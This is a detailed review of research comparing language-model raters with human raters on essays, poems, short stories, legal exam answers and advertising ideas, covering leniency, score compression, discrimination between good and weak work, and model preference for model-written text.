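These results don't show that Claude is harsher than people, because people never scored the plots on the same scale. Lu and colleagues labelled the plots by who wrote them, then checked the labels by showing annotators 100 pairs, each with one human-written and one model-written plot. The annotators found the human plot more creative in 88 of them. A plot can be the more creative of two and still deserve a 3, so perhaps a human panel would also have passed only a small share of the 150.

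GPT-4o did about as badly as Claude in a smaller check on 60 texts. It sorted 52% of them correctly, about the same as guessing. It is unclear from the published figures how many of the human-written plots it passed.

For research papers, Lu and colleagues do give human and model scores on the same scale. Reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rated the contribution of each submission from 1 to 4. Several models then scored 74 of these papers from their introductions, again as "a rigorous reviewer" and with a reminder that the conference accepts no more than 30% of submissions. Averaged over the 28 published groups of papers, the contribution scores were:

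| Rater | Average contribution score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 2.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.80 |
| GPT-4o | 3.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.98 |

GPT-4o scored 26 of the 28 groups higher than the reviewers did. The reviewers had the whole paper and may have found faults that an introduction doesn't reveal. Even so, instructions to be rigorous did not make GPT-4o a severe rater, and Claude 3 Haiku gave almost everything full marks under the same instructions.

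### Changing the model, the version or the instructions

Changing the model can shift scores from above the human average to below it, even when the works, instructions and human scores stay the same. On the ninth-grade essays in Estonia, where GPT-4o was slightly generous, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.71 points above the human average and its o4-mini matched it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.11 points below the human average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.66 below.

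Two older studies also found large differences between models, but differed on whether models usually score higher or lower than people. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), GPT-4, o1 and Mixtral gave higher marks than teachers, while Llama 3's marks were close to the teachers'. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), ChatGPT and Llama both scored 1,783 essays lower on average than two human raters did. On a six-point scale, ChatGPT averaged 1.90 and Llama 3.62, while the human raters averaged 4.26 and 4.27.

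A new version of a model can reverse the direction too. Sunkavalli's five comparisons of older and newer models produced these changes on the Brazilian essays:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average mark (out of 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |
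| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |

Llama 3.3 was a slightly generous marker, while Llama 4 was slightly harsh. Updates did not consistently make models more lenient or harsher, even within one company. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. On the American essays, however, that second update, from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, made the model a little less harsh on average, so its effect on one kind of essay did not predict its effect on the other.

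Changing the instructions has also moved the scores, though usually without changing whether models score higher or lower than people. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models (three versions of Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models) mark nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. Each model marked the essays once with a short prompt, which gave little more than the scale and the names of any separate qualities to be scored, and once with the full marking guide.

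Every model's average score was below the human average with both prompts and in all three collections. The full guide made all five models less harsh when they gave a single overall mark from 1 to 6, and the larger GPT-OSS model went from 1.47 points below people to 0.68 below. In a collection with separate marks for content, organisation and language, the full guide made all five models harsher.

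Sunkavalli asked the models to give each Brazilian essay one score out of 1000 instead of five separate marks. This made some models harsher and others more lenient. The largest change was 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks, or about 140 points, which is more than any of the version updates caused.

Instructions meant to improve a model's marking can move its marks further from those people give. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested 27 prompts with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on psychology assignments from three British universities. Even with the most accurate prompt for each model, all three marked lower than the staff at every university, by 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100. Telling GPT-5.4 how grades were usually distributed lowered its marks by a further 0.9 points on average. Adding a warning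 against bunching marks in the middle lowered them by another 0.2.

In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), changing the prompt only moved GPT-4's grades between somewhat more lenient than the human graders' and level with them. Lu and colleagues may have found a larger effect. When they gave GPT-4o and Claude criteria for novelty without the longer procedure they eventually adopted, the scores were often in the middle and upper part of the scale, with few 1s and 2s. This suggests that instructions can make a generous rater of creative work strict, but Lu and colleagues don't publish the averages needed to measure the change.

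### Genre and the strictness of the human raters

The role of genre is harder to establish. Model raters have mostly been generous with stories and drawings and mostly harsh with essays, but those studies also used different models, instructions and human raters. None of them had one model score both essays and stories under the same conditions. In the closest study, by Addis and colleagues, the gap between ChatGPT's scores and the judges' depended on the kind of work, but ChatGPT was never harsher on average.

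Results for essays and stories may differ because essay markers deduct points for mistakes. Kucia and colleagues compared human scores for separate qualities with those from their most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, using the short prompt and five-point scales. In essays by English learners, the model scored grammar 1.04 points lower than people did, but cohesion only 0.12 lower. In another collection, it scored language 0.50 lower and content 0.18 higher. The researchers suggest that people forgive errors as long as the meaning is clear, and note that their prompts did not tell the models who the writers were.

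Instructions for scoring creativity rarely mention grammar, so strictness about errors should lower those scores less. That would help explain why a model can score essays harshly and stories generously, but nobody in these studies tested it directly. Sunkavalli's results support it weakly, because the models scored the long narratives an average of 8% of the scale lower than people did, compared with 14% to 31% lower on the other three American sets. But the sets also had different scales and marking guides, which could have produced the smaller gap.

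When a model compresses its scores, whether it is more generous than people also depends on the quality of the work. In the British study, the models' marks were about 3 points higher than the staff's for assignments that staff had marked in the 50s, and about 12 points lower for first-class assignments.

It is unclear how often the strictness of human raters reverses the direction of the gap between model and human scores, but the Estonian study contains one example. Karjus and colleagues also had models mark 764 essays by twelfth-grade students. The marking guide sets a higher standard for these older students, and people gave them an average of 13.92 points out of 27, compared with 16.08 for the ninth-graders. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average hardly changed, at about 15.0 for the younger students and 15.7 for the older ones. It was therefore harsher than the human raters on the ninth-grade essays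 and more generous on the twelfth-grade essays.

GPT-4.1 already scored the younger students 1.71 points higher than people did, and the gap grew to 4.68 points for the older students. Neither model seems to have applied the higher standard that people used for the older students. However, the essays and the marking guide also differed between the age groups, so the effect of that standard can't be isolated. To isolate it, a study would need to compare one model's scores with those of two groups of people who rated the same works, as the poets and students did with the science-fiction poems.

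Karjus and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a second prompt with stronger instructions not to be lenient with the older students. Its average score fell by only 0.41 points and was still 4.27 points above the human average.

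## Do model raters tell good work from bad as well as people do?

A model rater can score everything too high and still tell good work from bad, but the evidence on how well models tell the two apart is mixed. GPT-4o gave almost the same marks to three legal texts that experts scored very differently. It was much better at separating amateur poems from published ones, and its predecessor GPT-4 judged short creative answers about as well as individual trained people did.

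### Three answers to a Polish legal exam

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set case. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. The official examining committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o marked the same texts, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

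| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4o | Claude: committee | GPT-4o | Bielik: committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Ruling and its logic (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
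| Total (100) | 37 | 88 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three answers, and GPT-4o passed them all easily. The committee's totals spanned 29 points, while GPT-4o's spanned 5 and reversed the committee's top two. Fitting a straight line to the three pairs of totals gives a b of about 0.13 in the earlier equation, so a ten-point difference between two answers on the committee's marks would shrink to little more than one point on GPT-4o's.

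The committee gave all three answers 0 out of 30 for legal provisions because the models cited articles that don't exist or misapplied real ones. GPT-4o gave each answer 28. This accounts for much of the difference between their overall scores, but none of the difference in how much each rater's scores varied between answers, since each gave all three the same mark on this criterion.

The spread came mostly from the construction of the judgment, where the committee's marks ran from 1 to 18 and GPT-4o's from 15 to 18. Bielik's judgment lacked a complete header and signatures, didn't properly identify the parties, and was dated before the appeal it decided. A person with a checklist could find most of these faults without legal training.

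GPT-4o can extract this kind of detail from Polish legal documents. In another part of the study, it answered yes-or-no questions about 101 real cases, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal, with an average accuracy of 97.7%. So an inability to read the text probably doesn't explain its high marks for Bielik. Karp and colleagues describe its written feedback as superficial. At first the committee found some of the models' judgments convincing too, and discovered the errors only on closer reading.

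Three legal texts are weak evidence about creative work. All three were poor, so they can't show how GPT-4o would have marked a good answer, although even a perfect one could have scored only 15 points more than Bielik's. Because models wrote all three, we can't separate general leniency from a preference for model writing. The committee probably knew it was marking models' work and may have been stricter as a result, but that wouldn't explain the large differences it saw between the answers.

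### Ninety poems, one at a time

Sawicki and colleagues ran a larger test on creative writing with 90 poems, 30 each from the leading magazine *Poetry*, minor magazines and an amateur forum. When GPT-4o classified the poems one at a time, it called 37 good, 42 medium and 11 bad. All 11 "bad" verdicts were right, so the remaining verdicts can be worked out by subtraction from the published totals. The last column counts "good" as 3, "medium" as 2 and "bad" as 1.

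| Source of the poems | Called good | Called medium | Called bad | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading magazine | 21 | 9 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Minor magazines | 15 | 15 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Amateur forum | 1 | 18 | 11 | 1.67 |
| All 90 poems | 37 | 42 | 11 | 2.29 |

The correct average would be 2.00, so GPT-4o was too generous by 0.29. It placed the poem too high in 34 of its 43 mistakes. It rated 19 of the 30 amateur poems medium or better.

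GPT-4o mainly distinguished amateur poems from published ones. It called 21 of the leading magazine's poems good, compared with 15 of the minor magazines', a difference small enough to be due to chance. Its average ratings for the top and bottom classes were about 1 apart, when they should be 2 apart. Any rater that makes mistakes will narrow this gap somewhat, because mistakes can only lower the ratings of poems in the top class and raise those of poems in the bottom class.

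Older versions of GPT-4 were more generous. The April 2024 version rated only one poem bad and gave an average score of 2.46, and the November 2023 version rated none bad and averaged 2.36. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.03, which was almost exactly right, and rated 20 poems bad, 16 of them correctly.

Claude also classified more poems correctly overall, with 54 to GPT-4o's 47. Yet GPT-4o's verdicts had a higher rank correlation with place of publication, at .62 compared with .57 for Claude. This is possible because placing many poems one class too high makes those verdicts wrong but affects the poems' ranking less. An editor who wanted to screen out weak submissions would do better with Claude, despite its lower correlation.

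### Fifteen poems at once

GPT-4o did better when it compared poems side by side. Sawicki and colleagues made 100 batches of 15 poems, five from each source, and asked the model to score and rank the poems in each batch. They then ordered all 90 poems by their average result. For quality, the correlation with place of publication was .82 using rankings and .77 using scores. For creativity, the correlations were .72 and .77. Claude did slightly better on quality, at .87 and .85.

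These correlations compare the order of sources in the model's list with a perfect order, which has 30 poems from the leading magazine, then 30 from minor ones, then 30 from the forum. Each poem placed in a third next to its correct one lowers the correlation by 1/120. GPT-4o's correlation was .82, so it put at least 68 of the 90 poems in the correct third, compared with 47 in the correct class when it judged them one at a time.

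The two kinds of magazine were still harder to tell apart. First place in a batch earned 15 points and last place earned 1, so perfect sorting would give the three sources averages of 13, 8 and 3. GPT-4o's averages for quality were 11.3, 9.3 and 3.5.

Side-by-side comparison may explain only part of the improvement. Each poem appeared in about 17 batches, which averaged out much of the random variation in individual verdicts, whereas the single-poem test used one verdict per poem. Dividing the ranked list into equal thirds also removes any effect of generosity, because 30 poems must go in the bottom third. Ranking may therefore help correct generous scores, but a fair test of whether it helps the model tell good poems from bad would compare it with the average of 17 separate single-poem verdicts on each poem.

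The batches may also have given GPT-4o extra information. The batch prompt required it to list the poems' file names in a format that included each poem's author and title, so the poets' names were apparently available to it. The prompt for single poems had a space only for the poem. A well-known poet's name could reveal that a poem came from the leading magazine, and Amabile's technique keeps creators anonymous to prevent this.

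### Does place of publication measure quality?

Sawicki and colleagues defend their criterion by comparing it to academic publishing, where researchers generally expect better papers in prestigious journals. The editors of *Poetry* screen submissions closely, smaller magazines also select what they print, and the amateur forum accepts anything. The people who assembled the collection also chose forum poems with no positive comments, which should make the bottom group reliably weak.

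But publication also depends on editors' taste. A magazine may prefer certain forms and subjects, and a model could learn to recognise those preferences without being able to tell a good example from a poor one. Minor magazines surely print some poems better than some in the leading one, so even an excellent judge could not achieve a perfect correlation.

The lay readers who favoured the amateur poems took part in the original study, *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2015). Their quality scores correlated with place of publication at −.33, and their scores for the writer's skill at −.35. Of nine criteria, only novelty correlated positively, at .38. GPT-4o clearly agreed with the editors more than these readers did, but that is a low standard. The study had no panel of poets, so it can't show whether GPT-4o judges poetry as well as experts do.

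The models may also have seen the poems in training, since the data could easily have included text from a magazine as famous as *Poetry*. A model that had memorized where a poem appeared could classify it without judging its quality. GPT-4o's single verdicts are evidence against such recall, because a model that had memorized the magazines should have separated the leading one from the minor ones more clearly. Published poems could still have been more familiar to GPT-4o than forum posts.

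One result fits that possibility. Sawicki and colleagues asked for separate scores on how much each poem differed from other poems the model had seen and how much it resembled them. A poem that scores high on one should score low on the other, but GPT-4o gave the leading magazine's poems the highest average on both (3.49 and 3.41 out of 5) and the forum's poems the lowest (1.64 and 2.13). Perhaps it recognised some of the magazine poems. The scores could also reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a work affects every separate score.

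Sunkavalli checked for memorised text in the essay audit by giving the models the first 150 words of an essay and measuring how closely their continuations matched the real one. None of the models showed signs of memorising either collection, though the test would miss text that a model could recognise but not reproduce. Sawicki and colleagues report no such check for the poems.

### The right average with the wrong scores

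A rater can match the human average while misjudging both weak and strong work. In *Grading the Graders*, Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues had eight instructors and two versions of ChatGPT mark 186 essays from an introductory psychology course, using the same detailed marking guide. ChatGPT 3.5 gave higher marks than the instructors on average, while GPT-4o's average was closer to theirs. But both versions were more lenient than the instructors on weak essays and stricter on strong ones. GPT-4o therefore resembles the compressed rater in the earlier example, whose mean matched the human mean.

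As with the Brazilian essays, luck in the human marks can produce this pattern even when neither rater compresses their marks. Suppose two equally good teachers mark a large pile of essays. Their marks have the same average, 60, and the same spread, and they correlate at .7. Essays that the first teacher marks at 40 will get an average of 60 − 0.7 × 20 = 46 from the second, and those the first marks at 80 will get an average of 74. The second teacher therefore seems six points kinder to weak essays and six points stricter on strong ones.

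This effect is called regression to the mean. If one sorts the essays by the second teacher's marks instead, the first teacher seems to be the one who compresses the marks.

Wetzler and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using a Bland–Altman analysis, which compares the difference between two raters' scores for each essay with the average of those scores, without treating either rater as the standard. It would show no tilt for the two teachers in the example, because their marks have the same spread. A tilt appears only when one rater's scores are more spread out. Even then, a wider spread in the instructors' marks could come from more random error instead of compression by the model. The study also used regression, which has the original problem if it predicts the model's marks from the instructors'.

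### Testing compression with a second marker

Sunkavalli addressed the problem more directly. The models were generous to the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and very harsh on the strongest fifth, but those essays had only one set of human marks. The American essays had two independent markers, so Sunkavalli grouped them by the first marker's scores and compared the models with the second marker. An essay that the first marker scored too low is no more likely than any other to be scored too low by the second. A model that doesn't compress its scores should therefore differ from the second marker by about the same amount in every group.

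The size of the effect varied between the four sets:

| Essay set | Change in the models' scores relative to the second marker's as quality rose |
|---|---|
| Set 1 | Fell for all 11 models; median slope 14% of the score range |
| Set 2 | No consistent change |
| Set 7 | Fell for all 11 models; median slope 27% of the score range |
| Set 8 (long narratives) | Rose; median slope 8% of the score range |

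As a control, Sunkavalli applied the same calculation to the first marker. On the two sets that showed compression, the first marker's slope was in the opposite direction to the models', so regression to the mean can't explain the models' results there. If anything, the method understates compression, because luck in the first marker's scores puts some average essays into the top and bottom groups.

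Comparing the models with the two human markers also directly tests how well models order essays. Depending on the set, the two people's marks correlated with each other at .62 to .77, and the best models' marks correlated with one person's at .51 to .69. On the long narratives, the best model agreed with that person more closely than the other person did (.69 compared with .62). Picking the best of eleven models after seeing the results favours the models somewhat, but the result is still notable because the narratives are the closest work in the audit to creative writing. Compression and poor discrimination need not occur on the same kind of work, and the narratives had neither.

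None of these models came from OpenAI, so the psychology essays are more direct evidence for GPT-4o. However, they had no second marker as a check.

### Advertising ideas that professionals barely separate

It is harder to measure how well raters tell good work from bad when the works are similar in quality. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 678 people, mostly advertising and marketing professionals, to compare short texts by 16 language models. The models had written insights, campaign ideas and deliberately wild ideas for 100 brands. In each of 11,012 comparisons, a participant saw two anonymous texts for the same brand and picked the better one.

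Bhat and colleagues turned the choices into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry method. If two models have scores θ₁ and θ₂, the estimated chance that people prefer the first one's text is

**1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))**

If two models have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one's text. The best model, DeepSeek Chat, scored 0.18 and the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored −0.27. With that difference of 0.45, people would prefer DeepSeek Chat's text to GPT-3.5 Turbo's only 61% of the time.

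GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then each judged the same pairs twice, once in each order. A text won only if the model rater chose it both times. The table gives the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ordering of the 16 models and the professionals'.

| What the instructions emphasised | Ideas | Wild ideas | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique, unexpected and unforgettable | .43 | .41 | .17 |
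| Original and surprising | .33 | .41 | .22 |
| Creativity balanced with craft | .35 | .57 | .52 |

GPT-4o's average correlation across the nine results is .38, compared with .43 for Claude and .23 for Gemini. Only two of GPT-4o's nine correlations are statistically significant, which requires about .50 when there are only 16 models to rank. Changing the instructions tripled GPT-4o's agreement with people on insights.

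Bhat and colleagues conclude that model raters can't replace professionals. The correlations show that one can't rely on GPT-4o to reproduce the professionals' ranking, but they are weaker evidence that it can't judge advertising, because that ranking is uncertain. If the votes were evenly spread, each model took part in about 460 comparisons for each kind of text, which leaves a standard error of roughly 0.09 on its score. The best and worst models for each kind were rarely more than 0.3 apart, so another panel of professionals would probably produce a noticeably different order.

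Professionals in different countries also disagreed. Americans preferred OpenAI's o3, while Australians and Britons preferred DeepSeek Chat and ranked o3 lower. Like the Americans, the three model raters often placed o3 near the top, although it was in the middle of the professionals' overall ranking. It would be more informative to compare how often GPT-4o chooses the same text as a professional with how often two professionals choose the same text.

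### Full marks for fluency

The benchmark also used GPT-4o to score the 16 models on more conventional creativity tasks, with 20 questions per task. When the task was to list as many new uses or improvements as possible, all 16 models averaged exactly 5.00 out of 5 for fluency, the number of ideas. The marking guide gave a 5 to any answer with nine or more ideas, which language models can easily produce, so a careful person following it would probably have given nearly the same marks. No such rule explains why Llama gave every model-written story full marks for creativity.

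For originality on the same task, GPT-4o did separate the models, with averages ranging from 2.95 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 4.35 for o3. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores were less informative because, for seven of the 16 models, it gave all 20 answers a 4. So GPT-4o's scores weren't the closest together here, although they were on the legal exam.

Across the four tasks, GPT-4o's scores for the qualities each task targeted correlated between −.10 and .33 with the professionals' ranking of the models. These correlations don't measure how well GPT-4o tells good answers from bad, because the professionals judged advertising ideas, not the answers GPT-4o scored. A model could be good at inventing uses for a traffic cone but poor at writing campaigns for Nike.

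### Short answers in German

The best evidence that a general-purpose model can match individual people comes from the Alternate Uses Task. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies in which trained people had scored 49,391 answers from 2,320 participants for creativity. It compared these human scores with those of GPT-4 and of two systems built for the task. The paper identifies the general-purpose model only as GPT-4, so that model's results may not apply to GPT-4o.

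GPT-4 received a short definition of creativity, with no scored examples, and rated each answer from 10 to 50. Its scores had a correlation of .55 with the average human score. Human raters don't agree perfectly either, so Saretzki and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with individual raters in the five studies that had at least three. They calculated how closely each rater's scores followed the panel's combined scores. GPT-4's average correlation was .74, the same as the human average. It was the weakest rater in one study and neither the best nor the weakest in the other four.

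This comparison may favor GPT-4 slightly. Saretzki and colleagues mention that more people than models contributed to the combined scores, which suggests that GPT-4's own scores were included. Including a rater's scores raises that rater's agreement with the combined scores, especially if the rater's scores are widely spread. The same is true of the human raters, but GPT-4's scores were spread relatively widely. When the researchers translated the answers into English first, GPT-4's average fell slightly to .72, and it was the weakest rater in three of the five studies.

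GPT-4 showed no sign of the compression seen on the legal exam, though it didn't make full use of the finer scale and mostly gave scores of 10, 15, 20, 30, 35 or 50. Human scores clustered in the lower and middle parts of the scale.

A rater can use a narrow range of scores and still tell good answers from bad, as OCSAI, another system in the study, shows. Its developers trained this version of GPT-4o mini on 27,000 human-rated answers. It gave 38% of the German answers exactly 2.3 out of 5, and 61.5% a score between 2 and 3. Yet its correlation with the combined scores was .80, above the human average, and it was the best rater in two of the five studies. Its small differences in score seem to have reflected real differences between answers.

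The task may have made agreement easier, because answers are usually a few words long and many are ordinary uses that any rater can recognise as uncreative. Saretzki and colleagues suggest that a high share of these ordinary answers could explain some of the stronger correlations. Results also varied widely by object and study. GPT-4's correlation with human scores was .84 for uses of a pen in one study and .20 for uses of car tyres in another, so a model that can tell good uses from bad for one object may not be able to for another.

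## Do model raters prefer writing by models?

Several studies have found that model raters score short stories by models well above stories by people. In one of them, ordinary readers did too, but readers with some training in writing preferred the human stories. Whether a model rater counts as biased towards model writing therefore depends partly on which readers it is compared with.

### Whose writing does the rater favour?

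Papers often call this bias "self-preference", but the term covers three different claims. GPT-4o might overrate only its own text, text by any OpenAI model, or text by language models in general. Either of the first two biases could distort the results when a company uses GPT-4o to choose between drafts by rival models. In a story competition, a general preference for model writing would put human entrants at a disadvantage.

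Most studies of creative writing compare a set of human works with a set of works by models, so they can detect only a general preference for model writing. To detect whether a rater favours its own text, a study needs several models that all score one another's work. Otherwise, a model that writes well will seem biased when it gives itself high scores.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran such a test with story ingredients instead of stories. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the other models' selections, Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, and Grok 4.3 scored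 its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly all the raters liked Kimi's selections. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each rater, and left out two raters that barely distinguished between selections. After these changes, the average advantage for a rater's own selections was 0.003 points.

Individual raters varied a lot, so that average could hide some models that favoured their own stories and others that scored their own more harshly. The experiment also removed prose style, which may be what a model favours in its own stories.

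In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) used essays and reports to test whether model raters favour texts by their own company's models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote a text for the same 30 briefs, and one current model from each company scored all 90 texts from 0 to 10. Popov then compared each rater's scores for its own company's texts with the scores expected from all the other combinations of rater and writer. For example, if GPT gives Claude's essay a 6 and Gemini scores GPT's essay half a point higher than Claude's, GPT's expected score for its own company's essay is about 6.5. A higher score suggests favouritism.

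By this measure, GPT-6.1 Sol overrated OpenAI's texts by 0.34 points and Gemini 4 Argon overrated Google's by 0.55, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 underrated Anthropic's by 0.28. Some current models seem to favour their maker's texts, but by no more than 6% of the scale. The gaps between human and model stories in the studies below are often much larger.

### Short stories by 60 people and 60 models

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the most obvious plot. The people were adults living in Britain, recruited online, and not professional writers. The researchers used four sets of words and had 431 stories left after removing those that were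 too short or too long.

Three groups scored the stories from 1 to 5 without information about who wrote them:

- two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience, whom the paper calls experts, scored every story;
- 96 lay readers scored 273 of the stories, with five readers per story;
- Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 scored every story, and the researchers averaged their scores.

| Quality | Trained raters: human stories | Model stories | Lay readers: human stories | Model stories | Model raters: human stories | Model stories |
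|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.41 | 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.47 | 2.33 | 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.96 | 2.01 | 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 2.86 | 4.14 |

On creativity, the trained raters scored the human stories 1.25 points higher than the models' stories. The lay readers favored the models' stories by 1.19 points, and the model raters favored them by 1.85. Dividing each gap by the typical standard deviation of scores within a group of stories gives effect sizes of about 1.9 for the trained raters, 1.5 for the lay readers and 2.8 for the model raters. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, so all three groups had very strong preferences.

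Favouritism towards a rater's own company can't explain the model raters' preference, which must extend to models from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each made three of the 60 models that wrote stories, and Google made four. Even if a rater gave 5s to all of its own company's stories when they deserved 1s, its average for all the models' stories would rise by less than 0.3 points.

The trained raters' scores are an imperfect standard. There were only two of them, and they also had to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each story. They were right 94% of the time, so any dislike of AI writing could have lowered their scores. However, the lay readers were right 81% of the time and still gave the models' stories higher scores.

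The number of stories each person read may matter as much as training. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared only twice. Someone who reads all 431 stories will notice this repetition and may stop finding such openings creative. The lay readers scored only about 14 stories each, and a model that receives each story in a separate request can't detect repetition across stories.

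Not every study with this task has found a preference for model writing. Ismayilzada and colleagues note that in earlier work by Orwig and others, neither lay readers nor GPT-4 as a rater found a significant difference in creativity between people's stories and those of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### GPT-4o and Persian sentences

Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used GPT-4o as a rater in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*. They took 100 short literary texts that ordinary Persian speakers had posted online, about love, longing, friendship, hope and despair, and had GPT-3.5 write 100 more on the same subjects. Two people scored all 200 from 1 to 5 for originality, flexibility, elaboration and fluency, which here meant correct grammar and natural phrasing rather than the number of ideas. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored the same texts.

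GPT-4o tended to score GPT-3.5's texts higher than the human-written ones. The table shows how well each model's scores agreed with the average of the two people's scores, measured by intraclass correlation.

| Quality | Human texts: GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-3.5's texts: GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | .64 | .65 | .57 | .46 |
| Fluency | −.26 | .39 | .63 | .69 |
| Flexibility | .61 | .46 | .67 | .55 |
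| Elaboration | .58 | .59 | .30 | .54 |

The negative figure can arise when two raters order the texts in roughly opposite ways or, in some versions of the statistic, when one rater's scores are much higher than the other's. People also found this quality hard to judge in the human texts, where their agreement with each other was only .42, compared with .78 on GPT-3.5's texts. Perhaps GPT-4o marked down informal Persian that native speakers found natural, but the correlation alone isn't enough to confirm that.

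Claude agreed with people more than GPT-4o did overall, and the researchers chose it as their rater. But its advantage on the human-written texts came entirely from fluency. On the other three qualities, GPT-4o's average agreement was slightly higher, at .61 compared with .57.

Tourajmehr and colleagues call GPT-4o's higher scores for GPT-3.5's texts a bias. Showing this would require the two human raters' average scores for both sets of texts, since they may have preferred GPT-3.5's by just as much. The reported correlations measure only agreement within each set, not the difference between the sets. And because OpenAI made both models, the result couldn't show whether GPT-4o gives higher scores to OpenAI's models in particular or to model writing in general.

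### Two models and their own stories

*Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), a University of Trento study, comes closer to testing whether models favour their own text. GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each wrote 1,071 stories of four to six sentences, again from sets of three words. Each model then scored its own stories and 997 human ones from an earlier study on a scale from 1 to 5.

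GPT-3.5 scored its own stories considerably higher than the human ones, giving many of its own a 4 and none a 1 or a 2. Claude scored its own stories only slightly higher.

Haim and colleagues conclude that both models favour their own stories. But neither model scored the other's stories, so GPT-3.5 might have liked Claude's just as much. The comparisons also lacked human scores for the models' stories. Lay readers in the previous study preferred models' stories on a very similar task, so GPT-3.5's preference could match theirs.

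Claude had a weaker preference for stories by models than GPT-3.5 did, but its scores for the human stories were less like people's. Their correlation with the scores of four human raters was .16, compared with .40 for GPT-3.5. The researchers had expected Claude, the newer model, to be closer to people.

### Do model raters share ordinary readers' taste?

The main objection to calling this a bias comes from the lay readers' scores. If ordinary readers also prefer models' stories, model raters may share their taste and differ only from experts.

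Another result from Ismayilzada and colleagues seems to support this. They tested which measurable features of a story predicted its creativity scores. The trained raters gave higher scores to stories whose content differed from that of other stories written from the same three words. The lay readers and the model raters both gave such stories lower scores, and both gave higher scores to stories with more different words. (Length and detail as possible causes are the subject of the next section.)

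This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis didn't account for who wrote each story, and the models' stories resembled one another and were longer. A rater who preferred them for any reason would therefore seem to dislike unusual content and like long stories.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied how readers' tastes differ, using five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 human readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, emotional variation and range of themes. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader would score higher, and recorded which features the model relied on most. They then grouped readers whose models relied on similar features.

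Two groups emerged. Predictions for one group, mostly lay readers, relied on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Predictions for the other, mostly critics and professional writers, relied more on themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. Literature students fell into both groups. The researchers hadn't told the program who was an expert, so the split is some evidence that experts and lay readers look for different things.

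Marco and colleagues use these differences to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI writing and others don't. For four of the datasets, they report how often readers favoured the AI's text:

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small, older model | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
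| Literary critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
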